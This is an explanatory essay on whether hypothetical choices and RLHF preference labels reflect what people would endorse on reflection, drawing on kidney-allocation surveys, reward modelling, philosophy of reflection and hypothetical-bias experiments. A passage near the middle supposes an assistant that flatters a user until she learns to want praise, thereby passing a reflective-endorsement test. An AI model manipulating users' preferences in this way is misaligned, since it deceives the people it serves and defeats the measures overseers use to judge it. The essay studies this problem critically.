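# Do hypothetical choice data capture what people would endorse on reflection?

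## What is the difference between a hypothetical choice, an act and a considered view?

In a hypothetical choice, a person picks between options in a described situation, with no consequence for themselves or anyone else. Survey researchers, economists and psychologists use such choices to find out what people value, because the method is inexpensive and can cover situations that nobody could arrange in real life. Developers of AI systems use a similar method when they pay people to judge which of two answers from a model is better, then train the model on those judgments. Both practices raise the question of how well these choices match what people do when something is at stake, and what they would stand by after thinking it over.

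Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked more than 400 people which of two patients should have priority when only one kidney is available. In one pair, Patient A has two dependent children, has waited nine years, would gain ten years of life from the transplant and has no criminal record. Patient B has four dependent children, has waited seven years, would gain fifteen years and has two convictions for serious crimes. The description also covers working hours, drinking, weight and the risk of rejection, and four of the eight facts favour each patient. Both patients are fictional, so a respondent who ticks B is making a hypothetical choice.

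Suppose the same woman sits on a hospital committee, and a kidney will go to whichever of two real patients she names. Her choice is now an act, which is a choice whose described consequences the chooser believes will happen. She may choose B again, or she may find that she cannot face Patient A's family after their nine years of waiting, and choose A. The definition depends on what she believes, so her choice is still an act if an experimenter has fooled her into thinking the kidney is real. If she thinks she is only filling in a form, her choice is hypothetical, even if a hospital later uses the form.

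Finally, give her a week, the medical facts and the best objections to each side, and ask which choice she would defend. Her answer is a fair attempt at her considered view, the judgement she would stand by after reflection. To hold that view is to endorse the choice on reflection. (How much reflection, and of what kind, is a hard question in its own right.)

Only the first of these answers comes from data; the committee and the week of thought are illustrations. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) draws on records of real decisions, using US registry data that list whether each kidney offer to a compatible patient ended in a refusal, a provisional acceptance or an acceptance. But those decisions were about whether one patient should take one kidney, while the survey respondent weighs two patients against each other. So even where acts are carefully recorded, they may not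 be the ones needed to check the hypothetical choice.

### When the answers come apart

With only two options on the form, at least two of the woman's three answers must coincide. Which two is an open matter.

Suppose she ticks B and then gives the real kidney to A. An economist would count this towards hypothetical bias, the average difference between what people say they would do or pay and what they do or pay when the choice is real. Her considered view must match either the tick or the act, but an observer who knows only those two choices cannot tell which. She would endorse the tick if she decided, on reflection, that four children outweigh two extra years on a list, and that she gave way in the committee room because she dreaded a scene. She would endorse the act if she decided that she had skimmed the form, and that only a real decision made her attend to nine years of waiting.

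Agreement between a hypothetical choice and an act also doesn't show that either matches the person's considered view. She could tick B, give the kidney to B, and later conclude that counting children in a patient's favour is unfair to people who have none. Her hypothetical bias would be zero, but both her choice and her act would differ from her considered view. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) reports this objection from some of its twenty interviews with members of the public about who should get a kidney.

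Four of the twenty people interviewed changed their minds about which facts matter while they were giving their reasons. One had said that a patient's working hours after the transplant should not count, but halfway through comparing two patients began to use the hours as a sign of the patient's quality of life. A single interview allows only limited reflection, and the revised opinions might not have lasted either. Still, these people's first answers alone would not have shown what they thought an hour later.

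### Answers with little or no preference behind them

The example so far assumes that the woman had a preference before anyone asked, but she may not have. A constructed preference is one that a person forms while answering, based on whatever the question makes salient, such as the number of children if that line comes first. A non-attitude is an answer that someone with no opinion gives out of politeness or to get through the form. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, trace the first idea to the psychologist Paul Slovic's 1995 work and the second to the political scientist Philip Converse, who reported in 1964 that people's answers on several political issues only weakly matched their own earlier answers.

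Ghafouri and colleagues concede that constructed preferences overlap with answers that have no preference behind them, and they separate the two by content. Someone comparing kidney patients has real considerations from which to construct a preference, even if different wording would have led her to a different one, whereas someone asked to rate the harmfulness of a routine greeting has none. A constructed preference is not necessarily false, since a week of careful thought also constructs one, and the person may go on to stand by it. The problem with a preference constructed in ten seconds is that it may depend on an incidental detail of how the question was presented.

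Forms often hide both conditions because they pose a forced choice, a question that offers only the listed options, with no way to answer "equal", "neither" or "don't know". The survey in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020) used forced choices, as is usual. Its 289 participants had to imagine that they were responsible for a single kidney and choose between two fictional patients.

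McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision Modeling*, tested what the missing option conceals. They put fifteen such pairs to two groups. The 60 people in one group had to pick a patient; the 62 in the other could also say that a coin should decide. The second group took the coin in 275 of 930 answers, or 30%. One might hope to repair forced data by assuming that undecided people split evenly, or by leaving them out, but neither works here:

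| How the votes are counted | Share for the more popular patient |
|---|---|
| Forced choice | 83% |
| Coin allowed, coin answers left out | 89% |
| Coin allowed, coin answers split half and half | 77% |

If the two groups were otherwise alike, these figures imply that people who would rather flip a coin pick the more popular patient about seven times in ten when they have to choose. They lean towards that patient but would prefer not to decide on that basis, and a forced choice counts their answer the same as any other vote. If the form includes a coin flip, all three of the woman's answers can differ. She might tick the coin, give the real kidney to A, and end up defending B.

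### How a preference label trains a model

AI developers collect picks of this sort for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people are likely to prefer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used the method on video games and simulated robots. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and typically took three to five seconds to answer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to OpenAI's GPT-3 with 40 contractors, and its version became standard. After a first round of training on answers that people wrote by hand, it runs as follows.

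1. The model produces two outputs (sometimes more) for the same prompt.
2. An annotator, a person paid or asked to judge AI outputs, marks the better one. The record of that judgement is a pairwise preference label.
3. The developers train a second model, the reward model, on the labels, so that it gives any output a score.
4. They train the first model further, adjusting it to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

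The labels affect many cases that annotators never saw. Ouyang and colleagues had rankings for about 33,000 prompts. A reward model trained on these rankings then scored whatever new text the language model wrote.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes RLHF as now one of several components of this stage of training, alongside training on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train directly on the preference labels, and many replace some or all of the human annotators with an AI judge. Preference labels matter most for questions of tone, tact, harm and fairness, which have no answer key. These are also the questions on which a considered view is most likely to differ from a quick one.

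Such a label is very nearly a hypothetical choice. Unlike the kidney patients, the two outputs are real and fully visible. But the annotator usually did not ask the question, will not act on the answer, and has no reason to think that one label among tens of thousands will change anything. A person who asks a chatbot for advice about her own illness and then picks between two replies is closer to acting. Companies collect such choices from users, though Lambert notes that they may use the data only to compare models.

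The forms differ in how strictly they require people to choose one option. Christiano and colleagues let people mark two clips as equally good or impossible to compare, and discarded the comparisons marked impossible. Lambert describes a common five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale without one. He adds that developers who collect these finer grades often reduce them to "A" or "B" before training.

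### From a share of votes to a score

A reward model needs a rule that connects choices to scores. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, a formula that turns the share of people choosing A over B into a difference between two scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here rA and rB are the scores of the two outputs. If 75% of annotators choose A, the odds are 3 to 1, so exp(rA − rB) = 3 and the difference in scores is ln 3, about 1.1. An even split gives a difference of zero. Only differences between scores affect the predictions, so adding ten points to every score would change none of them.

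Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive the formula from the random utility model of choice used in economics. Each option has a fixed value for the chooser. On each occasion a random disturbance shifts each value up or down, and the chooser takes the option with the higher total. If the disturbances are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a particular bell-like curve, the chance of choosing A is exactly the formula above. The fixed values require preferences to be complete, so that the chooser can rank any two options, and transitive, so that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The derivation therefore allows for people who waver around a preference but not for people who have none.

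The score difference between A and B depends only on the share of votes each receives. Suppose there are three groups of 100 annotators. In the first, 75 are firmly for A and 25 are firmly for B. In the second, everyone leans mildly towards A and would choose it three times out of four. In the third, 50 are convinced of A and the other 50 have no opinion and choose at random. Each group yields about 75% for A and a score difference of about 1.1, so a developer who saw only the totals could not tell which group produced them.

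### What the pipeline takes for granted

Ghafouri and colleagues question whether annotators' answers are preferences at all. They say this procedure assumes that annotators have preferences about the outputs, that the labelling task captures those preferences, and that aggregation recovers the true signal when annotators disagree.

Whether the third assumption holds depends on the kind of error in the labels. Random error averages out over many answers. Christiano and colleagues allowed for it by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time. At that rate, a true 75% would show up as 72.5%, and the score difference would shrink from 1.10 to 0.97, with A still ahead. Error that consistently favors one response can change which one wins. Suppose that 45% of annotators prefer A, and that one in five of the rest choose A only because it is longer. A then wins with 56%, and collecting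 a million more labels would measure that figure more precisely without correcting it.

Whether hypothetical choices can stand in for considered views depends on the first two assumptions, and on the third only to the extent that the errors are one-sided. How to combine the views of people who have thought hard and still disagree is a separate problem, studied in the literature on "pluralistic" alignment.

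Labels can accurately capture a preference that the annotator would not endorse on reflection. An annotator who reliably picks the more flattering of two answers, today and next month, has a preference in the ordinary sense, and her labels capture it. She might still be dismayed to learn that a company had trained a model on it. Ouyang and colleagues claimed only that their model was aligned to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their own labellers and researchers, "rather than any broader notion of 'human values'".

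## What counts as endorsing a choice on reflection?

An annotator who regrets her taste for flattery has a better judgement than the one her labels reflect, but philosophers disagree about how she would reach it. Some say she should bring her judgements and principles into agreement. Others ask what she would want if she knew all the relevant facts, or whether she accepts acting on the desire that moved her.

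Different definitions of endorsement on reflection can lead to different answers about the same choice. Suppose a chatbot user describes a plan to open a bakery and mentions that the lease is ready to sign. Reply A praises the plan warmly and adds a few small suggestions. Reply B warns that the rent will probably swallow the profits. An annotator picks A.

### Making judgements and principles agree

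Nelson Goodman described the first method in the 1950s, applying it to the rules of inductive reasoning. People give up a rule if it allows an inference they cannot accept, and give up an inference if it breaks a rule they refuse to change. John Rawls applied the method to ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and named it reflective equilibrium. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes it as "working back and forth" between judgements about particular cases and the principles that people believe govern them.

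Rawls called the starting points "considered judgements", a term easily confused with a considered view. Knight's *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* describes them as judgements made under idealised circumstances and without errors. Rawls excluded judgements that people make hesitantly, in distress or with something to gain. A considered view, by contrast, is what someone holds once they have stopped adjusting their views.

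The annotator believes that people deserve honest advice about money, but she chose Reply A, which is hardly honest. She can drop her choice or narrow her principle. Suppose she is much surer that nobody should crush a stranger's hopes uninvited, and she notices that the user never asked for criticism. She then limits her principle to advice people ask for, and keeps A.

According to the Encyclopedia.com article *Reflective Equilibrium*, Rawls would call this only a "narrow" equilibrium, and she must go on to consider rival moral theories and the arguments for and against her own. She might hear an argument that sparing the feelings of someone about to lose her savings is a kind of disrespect, and switch to B. It is unclear how many such arguments she has to hear. *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) points out that philosophers have often invoked the method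 but almost never tried to make it formally precise.

### What a better-informed self would want

A person reaches for a glass of bleach because she thinks it is water. The LessWrong post *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, by crazy88 and a co-author, uses this case to show why philosophers look past what people happen to want. Asking what she would want if she knew all the facts can also give the wrong answer. Someone who wants to see a film has good reason to look up the session times, but her fully informed self wouldn't bother because she already knows them.

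In *Moral Realism*, Railton (1986) avoids the problem by making the informed self an adviser. For him, what is good for a person is what she would want herself to want if she considered her actual situation with full and vivid knowledge of it and made no errors in reasoning about means. Brandt (1979) asks which desires would survive repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant facts. Smith (1994) asks what a fully rational version of the person would want her to do in her real circumstances.

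Brandt and Railton were mainly explaining what is good for a person. An annotator is choosing for a stranger, so Smith's version, which concerns reasons for action in general, suits her better. Her adviser knows how the bakery's accounts will look in three years and what it is like to lose one's savings. If the plan is bound to fail, the adviser would very likely want her to pick B. But she can't find out about those accounts just by thinking, so every kind of reflection open to her might lead to A even though full information would lead to B.

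### Wanting the desire that wins

Harry Frankfurt's 1971 article *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* is about what moves people to act. In *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*, Sider defines a first-order desire as a desire to do something, and a second-order desire as a desire to have some first-order desire. A second-order volition is stronger, in that the person wants a particular desire to be the one that produces her action.

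Frankfurt describes three drug addicts. The unwilling addict takes the drug but wants to act on his desire to abstain. The willing addict is glad of his craving and, according to *Frankfurt's Theory*, a set of teaching notes, would do whatever was necessary to get it back if it faded. The third, whom Frankfurt called a wanton, doesn't care which desire he acts on.

The annotator realises that she picked Reply A for its warmth, and she would rather tone did not decide her labels. This puts her in the position of the unwilling addict. She could still choose A over B for a reason she accepts, namely her principle about uninvited criticism. So her original pick fits her principles, goes against the advice of her informed self, and came from a motive she disowns. Many annotators may never have asked themselves whether tone should sway them. They are closer to the wanton, and have no second-order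 preference about tone for a researcher to find.

Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a second-order desire is only one more desire, so it is hard to see why it should overrule the others. If it needs the backing of a third-order desire, the series has no end. Frankfurt had said that a decisive commitment to one desire settles the question, however many further levels are possible. That describes how people stop, but a commitment made carelessly would still have little authority. The annotator's wish not to be swayed by flattery deserves weight mainly because she could give reasons for it, and those reasons rest on her principles.

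### Can one adviser judge every life?

Sobel (1994) argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that the ideal-adviser approach is unworkable. One of his objections, as described by crazy88 and their co-author, is that people's outlooks change, so their informed counterparts would change too. A woman's adviser at thirty may disagree with her adviser at sixty. Preferring one of them looks arbitrary, and combining them requires a rule for trading one outlook against another.

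He also holds that some lives can be judged only by living them, and that living one can make a person a worse judge of the next. An adviser would therefore have to live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and regain all the memories at the end. By then the adviser may see those lives very differently than when living them, or may have gone mad. After experiencing perfection, the adviser might even decide that the ordinary person is better off dead.

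Connie Rosati made a related criticism in 1995 (reviewed in Norlin 1995). She argues that what is good for a person must connect with what that person cares about, and that an adviser with richer sympathies may care about other things. Someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary self who loves chocolate wants her to. Rosati also doubts that such an adviser is possible, because an adviser changeable enough to fully appreciate both a life of close attention to others and a life of cheerful obtuseness would have no basis for preferring either.

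Norlin replies that Rosati has shown only that such a being is hard to imagine, not that it is impossible. He adds that the arguments apply only to an adviser who knows everything, not to a standard based on what the person herself is capable of knowing. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers the worry about caring by counting a person's ideals among her motives, so an adviser who appeals to her ideals appeals to something she already cares about. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, limits the advice to what the informed self could reliably convey to the actual one. More recently, Zhuang (2025) has argued that Railton's account either has no authority over the person or is circular.

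In reply, crazy88 and a co-author distinguish a definition of what is good for people, which has to work in every case, from a method of finding out, which can be roughly right. This is the most useful reply for anyone checking survey answers or preference labels. They suggest simulating many versions of a person, extrapolated from different starting times and along different paths, and letting them vote and trade. This would deal with the clash of outlooks without requiring amnesia, but each version would still be ignorant of most lives, and someone would have to decide which versions to include.

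This matters little when one checkable fact, such as the safe dose of a drug, decides between two outputs, but it matters a good deal in the kidney survey, where a healthy respondent weighs years on a waiting list without ever having been on one.

### Does the order of reflection settle the result?

Suppose the woman with the kidney form spends Monday with patients who have waited nine years, and Tuesday with the children of patients who died. By Wednesday she may have settled on a principle about fairness to those who wait. If she had made the visits in the opposite order, she might have settled on a principle about dependants and treated the claims of those who wait as exceptions to it.

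*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) provides some evidence for such a mechanism. It reviews psychological studies in which people who had made a choice came to value the chosen option more and the rejected one less. The effect appeared most often when the initial preference was weak or uncertain, which is also when reflection is most needed.

Enough reflection may cancel the effect of order for some questions, but Rawls did not assume that there is only one reflective equilibrium to reach. A researcher can vary the order and see which answers stay the same. If different orders lead similar people to choose different patients, there is no single considered view on that pair, and a label for either patient records one of several views the person could have come to hold.

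### Is there a true preference under the errors?

Many economists who study people's mistakes treat a choice that departs from the rules of rational choice as an error, and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen without it. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, discuss a case in which a doctor must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient who earlier gave inconsistent answers to a survey of hypothetical choices. Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker proposed in 2001 that the doctor estimate how far the patient overweights losses and misjudges probabilities, reset both to their "unbiased" values, and act on the corrected preferences.

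The method assumes that people have consistent underlying preferences. Infante and colleagues accept that this is sometimes reasonable. For example, when energy suppliers sell an identical product at different prices, a customer who pays more has made a mistake. But they also describe an experiment in which students put a median value of $7.12 on a coffee mug when they were selling it and $3.12 when they were choosing between the mug and money. The way the question is asked seems a poor reason for the value to double, but we can't tell from the data which value is the mistake.

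Their main argument concerns a man called Joe, who takes cream cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is at the front. They imagine giving him Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory, Gandhi's self-control and all published information, while leaving his feelings unchanged, and ask whether this "SuperReasoner" would choose the same food wherever it stood. He knows what the fruit would do for his health and how much he'd enjoy the cake. If those facts don't settle which is better for him, he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking whatever is in front. Perfect reasoning removes the effect of position only if Joe's reasons already favour one food. Assuming that they always do means imagining a rational agent inside Joe, with a full set of preferences that his psychology stops him from acting on.

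A real case of reflection shows the difficulty well. The statistician Leonard Savage held that a rational person ranks gambles by expected utility, the value of each outcome weighted by its probability. He then considered two choices devised by Maurice Allais, one between Gambles 1 and 2 and the other between Gambles 3 and 4. Savage rewrote them as a draw from 100 lottery tickets:

| Ticket drawn | Gamble 1 | Gamble 2 | Gamble 3 | Gamble 4 |
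|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 | $0 | $500,000 | $0 |
| 2–11 | $500,000 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 | $2,500,000 |
| 12–100 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 | $0 |

Savage first preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. In each pair, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever gamble is chosen. On tickets 1 to 11, Gamble 1 pays the same as Gamble 3, and Gamble 2 pays the same as Gamble 4. So if tickets that make no difference should be ignored, anyone who prefers Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 should also prefer Gamble 3 to Gamble 4. Savage switched to Gamble 3 and thought he had corrected an error.

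Savage could have been just as consistent by keeping his preference for Gamble 4 and giving up his preference for Gamble 1. He could also have kept both first answers and given up the theory. He wrote that such cases have to be decided by reflection, with deduction "of little relevance". His preference for Gamble 3 was certainly a considered view, but it is much harder to believe that he had held it all along and that a mistake had hidden it.

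Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above*, defends preference purification without assuming an inner rational agent. Beck relies on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, rather than on a flawless reasoning process inside her, and this answers the psychological complaint. But a student could consistently value the mug at $3.12 or at $7.12, so coherence alone does not determine the price. If the student has to settle the price by reflecting, a label that differs from her considered view is not necessarily a distorted version of it.

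### Judging by the preferences a person ends up with

Kanwal and Tran put reflection into a formula for judging AI systems. They treat a person's preferences as part of what changes while she uses the system. Write θₜ for her preferences at time t, and τ for the whole course of events up to a final time T, including what the AI did, how it presented the options and what she believed. Their condition of reflective endorsement is then

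D(τ; θ_T) < ε

where D measures how dissatisfied she is with τ when she looks back with her final preferences, θ_T. It is high if she would prefer some readily available change to what happened, and ε is the most dissatisfaction that the designers will tolerate.

The baker might use an assistant for a year and find its blunt warnings annoying in March but be grateful for them by December. The formula would count in favour of the warnings, even though a preference label collected in March would count against them.

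Now suppose an assistant praises everything she does. By December she has learned to want praise, looks back on the year with delight, and would change nothing. D is again close to zero, so the assistant passes, but it does so by creating the preferences that lead her to approve of it.

Kanwal and Tran know that an AI can manipulate people in this way, so they add further conditions. One caps the gap between her preferences and those she would be expected to have under a baseline, both at each moment and in total. (They describe the cap at each moment as a limit on the speed of change, but as written it limits only the size of the gap, which could open in a day.) Another forbids the AI to make her factual beliefs less accurate, and a third limits conflict between her passing wants and her longer-term values. These conditions would rule out an assistant that misled her about the rent, but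 they might not rule out one that taught her to enjoy praise slowly enough to stay under the cap.

Someone also has to choose the baseline. It could be minimal intervention or, in education, a human tutor, and a change that looks excessive compared with one may look ordinary compared with the other. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that such choices are normative. Carroll and colleagues had suggested that designers play safe by accepting only what is at least as good as inaction under every set of preferences the person might have, but Kanwal and Tran reply that this would often mean doing nothing. So a person's later preferences are useful evidence about an AI's conduct only if there is some independent reason to trust how the person came to have them.

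### Four tests of a choice

Researchers can't run an experiment with an ideal adviser, but they can test whether people keep a choice after seeing new material. They need a comparison group that answers the same question twice without the new material, because some people change their answers just from being asked again.

The simplest kind of reflection is reconsidering with better information. Annotators who picked Reply A could see local rents and the survival rate of new bakeries, then choose again. If they keep A, they weren't relying on a mistake about those facts. They may still be relying on another mistake, or lack something that no fact sheet can supply, like the person in Sobel's *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) who would love pineapple if he tried it. Whoever selects the facts can also steer the answer, towards B with figures on bankruptcy or towards A with interviews with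 bakers who are glad they took the risk.

Testing a choice against the person's own principles takes more care, since people can invent a principle to fit the answer they have just given. It would be better to collect the principles weeks earlier, note how sure people are of each, and include some about whether things like tone or length should sway a judge. The researcher then points out any clash and lets the person change the choice, the principle or neither. Someone who keeps the choice and can say what was wrong with the principle has shown that the choice fits the rest of what she thinks, though a consistent bigot could show the same. Someone who changes the choice may only be embarrassed at looking inconsistent.

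Asking people the same question at different times filters out the effects of mood, tiredness and hunger. Infante and colleagues describe a field experiment in which workers chose a snack for the following week. Those who chose in the late afternoon were more likely to pick an unhealthy one. A preference that depends on the time of day will not survive repeated asking. But people can repeat an answer without reflecting on it, so the annotator who likes flattery will pass this test every month. Failing it isn't always a bad sign either, because a person may change their answer after learning something new.

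Showing people others' reasons comes closest to what Rawls meant by going beyond a narrow equilibrium. Researchers could show annotators who picked A the best arguments from those who picked B, and vice versa. Someone who still picks A but can restate the case for B fairly understands that case, though she may be stubborn. Someone who switches may have seen a better reason, or may be following the majority or being swayed by fluent writing. Researchers can reduce the pressure to conform by not saying how many people hold each view. Fluency is harder to control, particularly if a chatbot writes the arguments, so researchers should check whether an equally fluent case for A would switch the same people back. If it would, their switch to B is no better evidence of what they endorse than their first pick was.

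## Do people do what they say they would do?

People's considered views are hard to observe, but researchers can see how people act by giving a choice real consequences. They present the same options twice, once hypothetically and once with real money or real harm at stake, and compare the choices.

Hypothetical bias measures only how much the average differs between what people say they would do and what they do. It doesn't measure how well each person's answer predicts that person's act. Suppose three people say they would give $10, $20 and $40 to a charity, and later give $5, $10 and $20. Their average gift is half what they said, but their answers correctly predicted who would give most. If they instead gave $40, $10 and $20, the average would be unchanged, but their answers would have poorly predicted what each person gave. To test individual predictions, researchers need the same people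 to answer the hypothetical question and make the real choice, and many experiments use separate groups.

### How far do people overstate what they would pay?

Economists usually ask about willingness to pay, the most a person would give for something. In a 1995 experiment, for instance, researchers asked members of a church group what they would pay for an electric juicer. Dividing the average hypothetical amount by the average real payment gives a ratio, which is 1 if there is no bias and 2 if people say they would pay twice what they actually pay.

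For years, the usual estimate was that people say they would pay two or three times what they actually pay. A panel set up by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration suggested halving hypothetical values. In 2001, John List and Craig Gallet published a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) of 58 comparisons from 29 studies and found that people overstated their values about threefold. Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2003), in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, pooled 83 comparisons from 28 studies and found a median ratio of hypothetical to actual values of only 1.35.

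The two teams included different studies. Murphy and colleagues found 59 studies with both hypothetical and real values, then kept only comparisons that used the same method for both, measured what people would pay rather than what they would accept, and reported the result in money. The rule about methods matters most. A 1987 study by Brookshire and Coursey, which List and Gallet had included, used an open-ended question to get the hypothetical values and an auction to get the real ones. It produced ratios of 28.20 and 25.79, but the effect of hypothetical bias can't be separated from the effect of changing the method.

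One of List and Gallet's main conclusions, that bias is larger when people state what they would accept to give something up, also depended on those two ratios. When Murphy and colleagues reran the analysis without them, the difference was no longer significant. Another main conclusion, that bias is larger for public goods than for private goods such as a juicer, held up well. Public goods, such as a protected wetland, are those people can enjoy whether or not they pay. In Murphy and colleagues' own larger sample, though, the evidence for this difference was weak.

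The choice of average also matters. The mean ratio in Murphy and colleagues' sample was 2.60, close to the older estimates, because a few studies found enormous gaps. Five studies with ratios of 1.0, 1.2, 1.35, 1.5 and 7.95 would have the same median and mean as that sample, although four of the five found an overstatement of 50% or less. "About three times" is therefore a poor forecast of what a new study will find. *Accurately Measuring Willingness to Pay for Consumer Goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) pooled 77 studies and put the average overstatement at 21%. Those studies covered only consumer goods, for which List and Gallet's results suggest a smaller bias.

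When a survey is used to find out which of two things people prefer, the size of the bias matters less than whether it is the same for both. People who double every figure still put the options in the right order. But a woman who would really pay $12 for the juicer and $10 towards the wetland might overstate the first by a fifth and double the second. She would then say $14.40 and $20, and the survey would wrongly record that she prefers the wetland.

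Murphy and colleagues also found less bias when people chose among stated amounts, or said yes or no to a price, than when they named a figure or bid in an auction. That is mildly encouraging for pairwise comparisons, but agreeing to a price is a different task from picking between A and B. The meta-analysis also left out 13 yes-or-no studies because they reported only percentages.

### Why the gap opens, and what researchers do about it

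No accepted theory explained hypothetical bias when Murphy and colleagues wrote, so they could only test the features that studies happened to record. Several explanations are possible. Someone answering a survey doesn't have to pay, so she may not think about what else she needs the money for. She may also want to look generous. Or she may think a high answer makes it more likely that a wetland will be protected at other people's expense.

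The real payment can be off as well. A person who values the wetland at $10 may give nothing and hope that others pay for it. Both meta-analyses treat cash payments as an unbiased measure of value, which is reasonable for a juicer but a strong assumption for a wetland. Some of the apparent overstatement for public goods may be people paying less than the thing is worth to them. (Whether the statement or the payment is nearer to what they would endorse is the subject of the next section.)

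One of the three main remedies for overstated answers is a cheap-talk script. Before asking the question, researchers warn people that respondents tend to say they would pay more than they really would, and ask them to answer as if the money were due now. This should help people who forgot about their other expenses, but it may also lead people who were answering accurately to lower their answers.

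In a certainty follow-up, researchers ask people who said yes how sure they are, then count only the confident ones. Suppose 60 people in 100 say they would pay $20 for something, and 40 really would. If the researchers count only those who rate their certainty at 8 or more out of 10, perhaps 40 remain, which matches the true number. But ten of those 40 might refuse to pay, and ten of the people left out might have paid. The researchers also have to choose the cut-off, and they can only know whether 8 works better than 7 by comparing the answers with real payments.

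The third remedy is to tell respondents that their answers may count, for example because the researchers will carry out the choices on one form in every hundred, or because a local council will read the results. If respondents believe this, their choices are no longer purely hypothetical. The method works only where somebody can deliver what the question describes, so it suits questions about buying a juicer better than trolley dilemmas.

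Murphy and colleagues found some weak evidence that warnings given beforehand and corrections made afterwards reduce bias. They grouped the two together, so we can't tell from their results which works better. A correction, such as dividing everyone's figure by 1.35, can also fix the average without improving any individual's answer.

### Do average choices shift when someone could get hurt?

Studies of choices about money mostly test whether people overstate how much they would pay. In moral choices, people may misjudge which option they would take. Psychologists have far fewer experiments on this because it is hard to make real harm depend on a participant's decision.

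In *What we say and what we do* (2012), FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues gave 20 people in Cambridge £20 each. In each of twenty rounds, a participant could pay up to £1 to weaken or cancel an electric shock to someone they believed was another volunteer, and then watched that person's hand on a video feed. Any money left at the end could grow up to tenfold, to a maximum of £200. The supposed volunteer was working with the experimenters, who had filmed the shocks in advance. A separate group of 26 read a description of the situation and said what they would do.

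When the shocks were real, people kept £12.52 on average, and all of them kept something. Those who only imagined the shocks kept £1.53. Of another 88 volunteers, 74% had predicted the opposite, that participants would keep less when the shocks were real.

The gap is large, but the two groups answered slightly different questions. The written version asked whether people would spend their £20 to stop the shocks or keep it. Its published mean and standard deviation match a split in which two of the 26 participants kept everything and the other 24 kept nothing. In the real version, participants could spend part of the money. They spent about 37p a round on average, and someone who does that can feel that she has helped. The written version gave people no obvious way to say they would split the money, so part of the gap may come from how the question was asked.

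The groups also had different information. Participants in the real version had felt a low-level sample shock, which they rated at about 3 out of 10 for pain, while the others had only the description "painful but harmless". In a second study, FeldmanHall and colleagues added context to the hypothetical version, and with each addition the answers moved closer to what people had done in the real one. Some apparent hypothetical bias may therefore come from sparse descriptions, which researchers can fix without hurting anyone.

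In a sacrificial dilemma, a person decides whether to harm one individual to spare several, and gains nothing personally. *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets, 2018) describes an experiment that gave students at Ghent University a real dilemma of this kind, using mice. The students entered a room one at a time and saw two cages wired to a shock machine, one holding five mice and the other holding one. An experimenter said that in 20 seconds the five mice would receive a very painful but non-lethal shock unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse instead. The machine delivered no shock, whatever the student chose.

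Of the 192 students who faced the cages, 84% pressed the button, sacrificing the one mouse. Of another 83 students from the same course who only read a description, 66% said they would press it. According to the best-known theory of such dilemmas, emotion makes people refuse to harm one to save others, and calculation makes them willing to do it. Bostyn and colleagues point out that, if so, the stress of a real choice should have made people less willing to press.

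Bostyn and colleagues asked the students afterwards how sure they had been that no shock would come, and the average answer was 55%. Strictly speaking, a choice is an act only if the chooser believes in its consequences, and many of these students were unsure. But their discomfort averaged 5.3 on a seven-point scale, and leaving out the most sceptical students did not change the results, so it seems fair to treat their choices about the button as close to acts.

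*Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, by Colman, Gold and Pulford, describes their 2014 study involving an orphanage in Uganda, which found a shift the other way. Participants could click a switch that saved five children from losing a meal but made another child lose one. Fewer people clicked when the meals were real than when they were hypothetical.

| Choice | Imagined | Real |
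|---|---|---|
| Average kept of £20 while a stranger receives shocks | £1.53 | £12.52 |
| Moved a shock from five mice to one | 66% | 84% |
| Moved the loss of a meal from five children to one (British participants) | 91% | 80% |
| Moved the loss of a meal from five children to one (Chinese participants) | 73% | 49% |

Colman and colleagues discuss one possible explanation, the economist George Loewenstein's "hot–cold empathy gap". People who are calm misjudge how strong feelings will affect them, and can overestimate how bad an unpleasant feeling will be. This would explain the mouse result if people imagined that shocking a mouse would be unbearable, then found that they could do it. It might also explain the Cambridge result, if watching the shocks was easier than participants had imagined. The meals are harder to explain this way, because people were less willing to intervene than they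 had expected.

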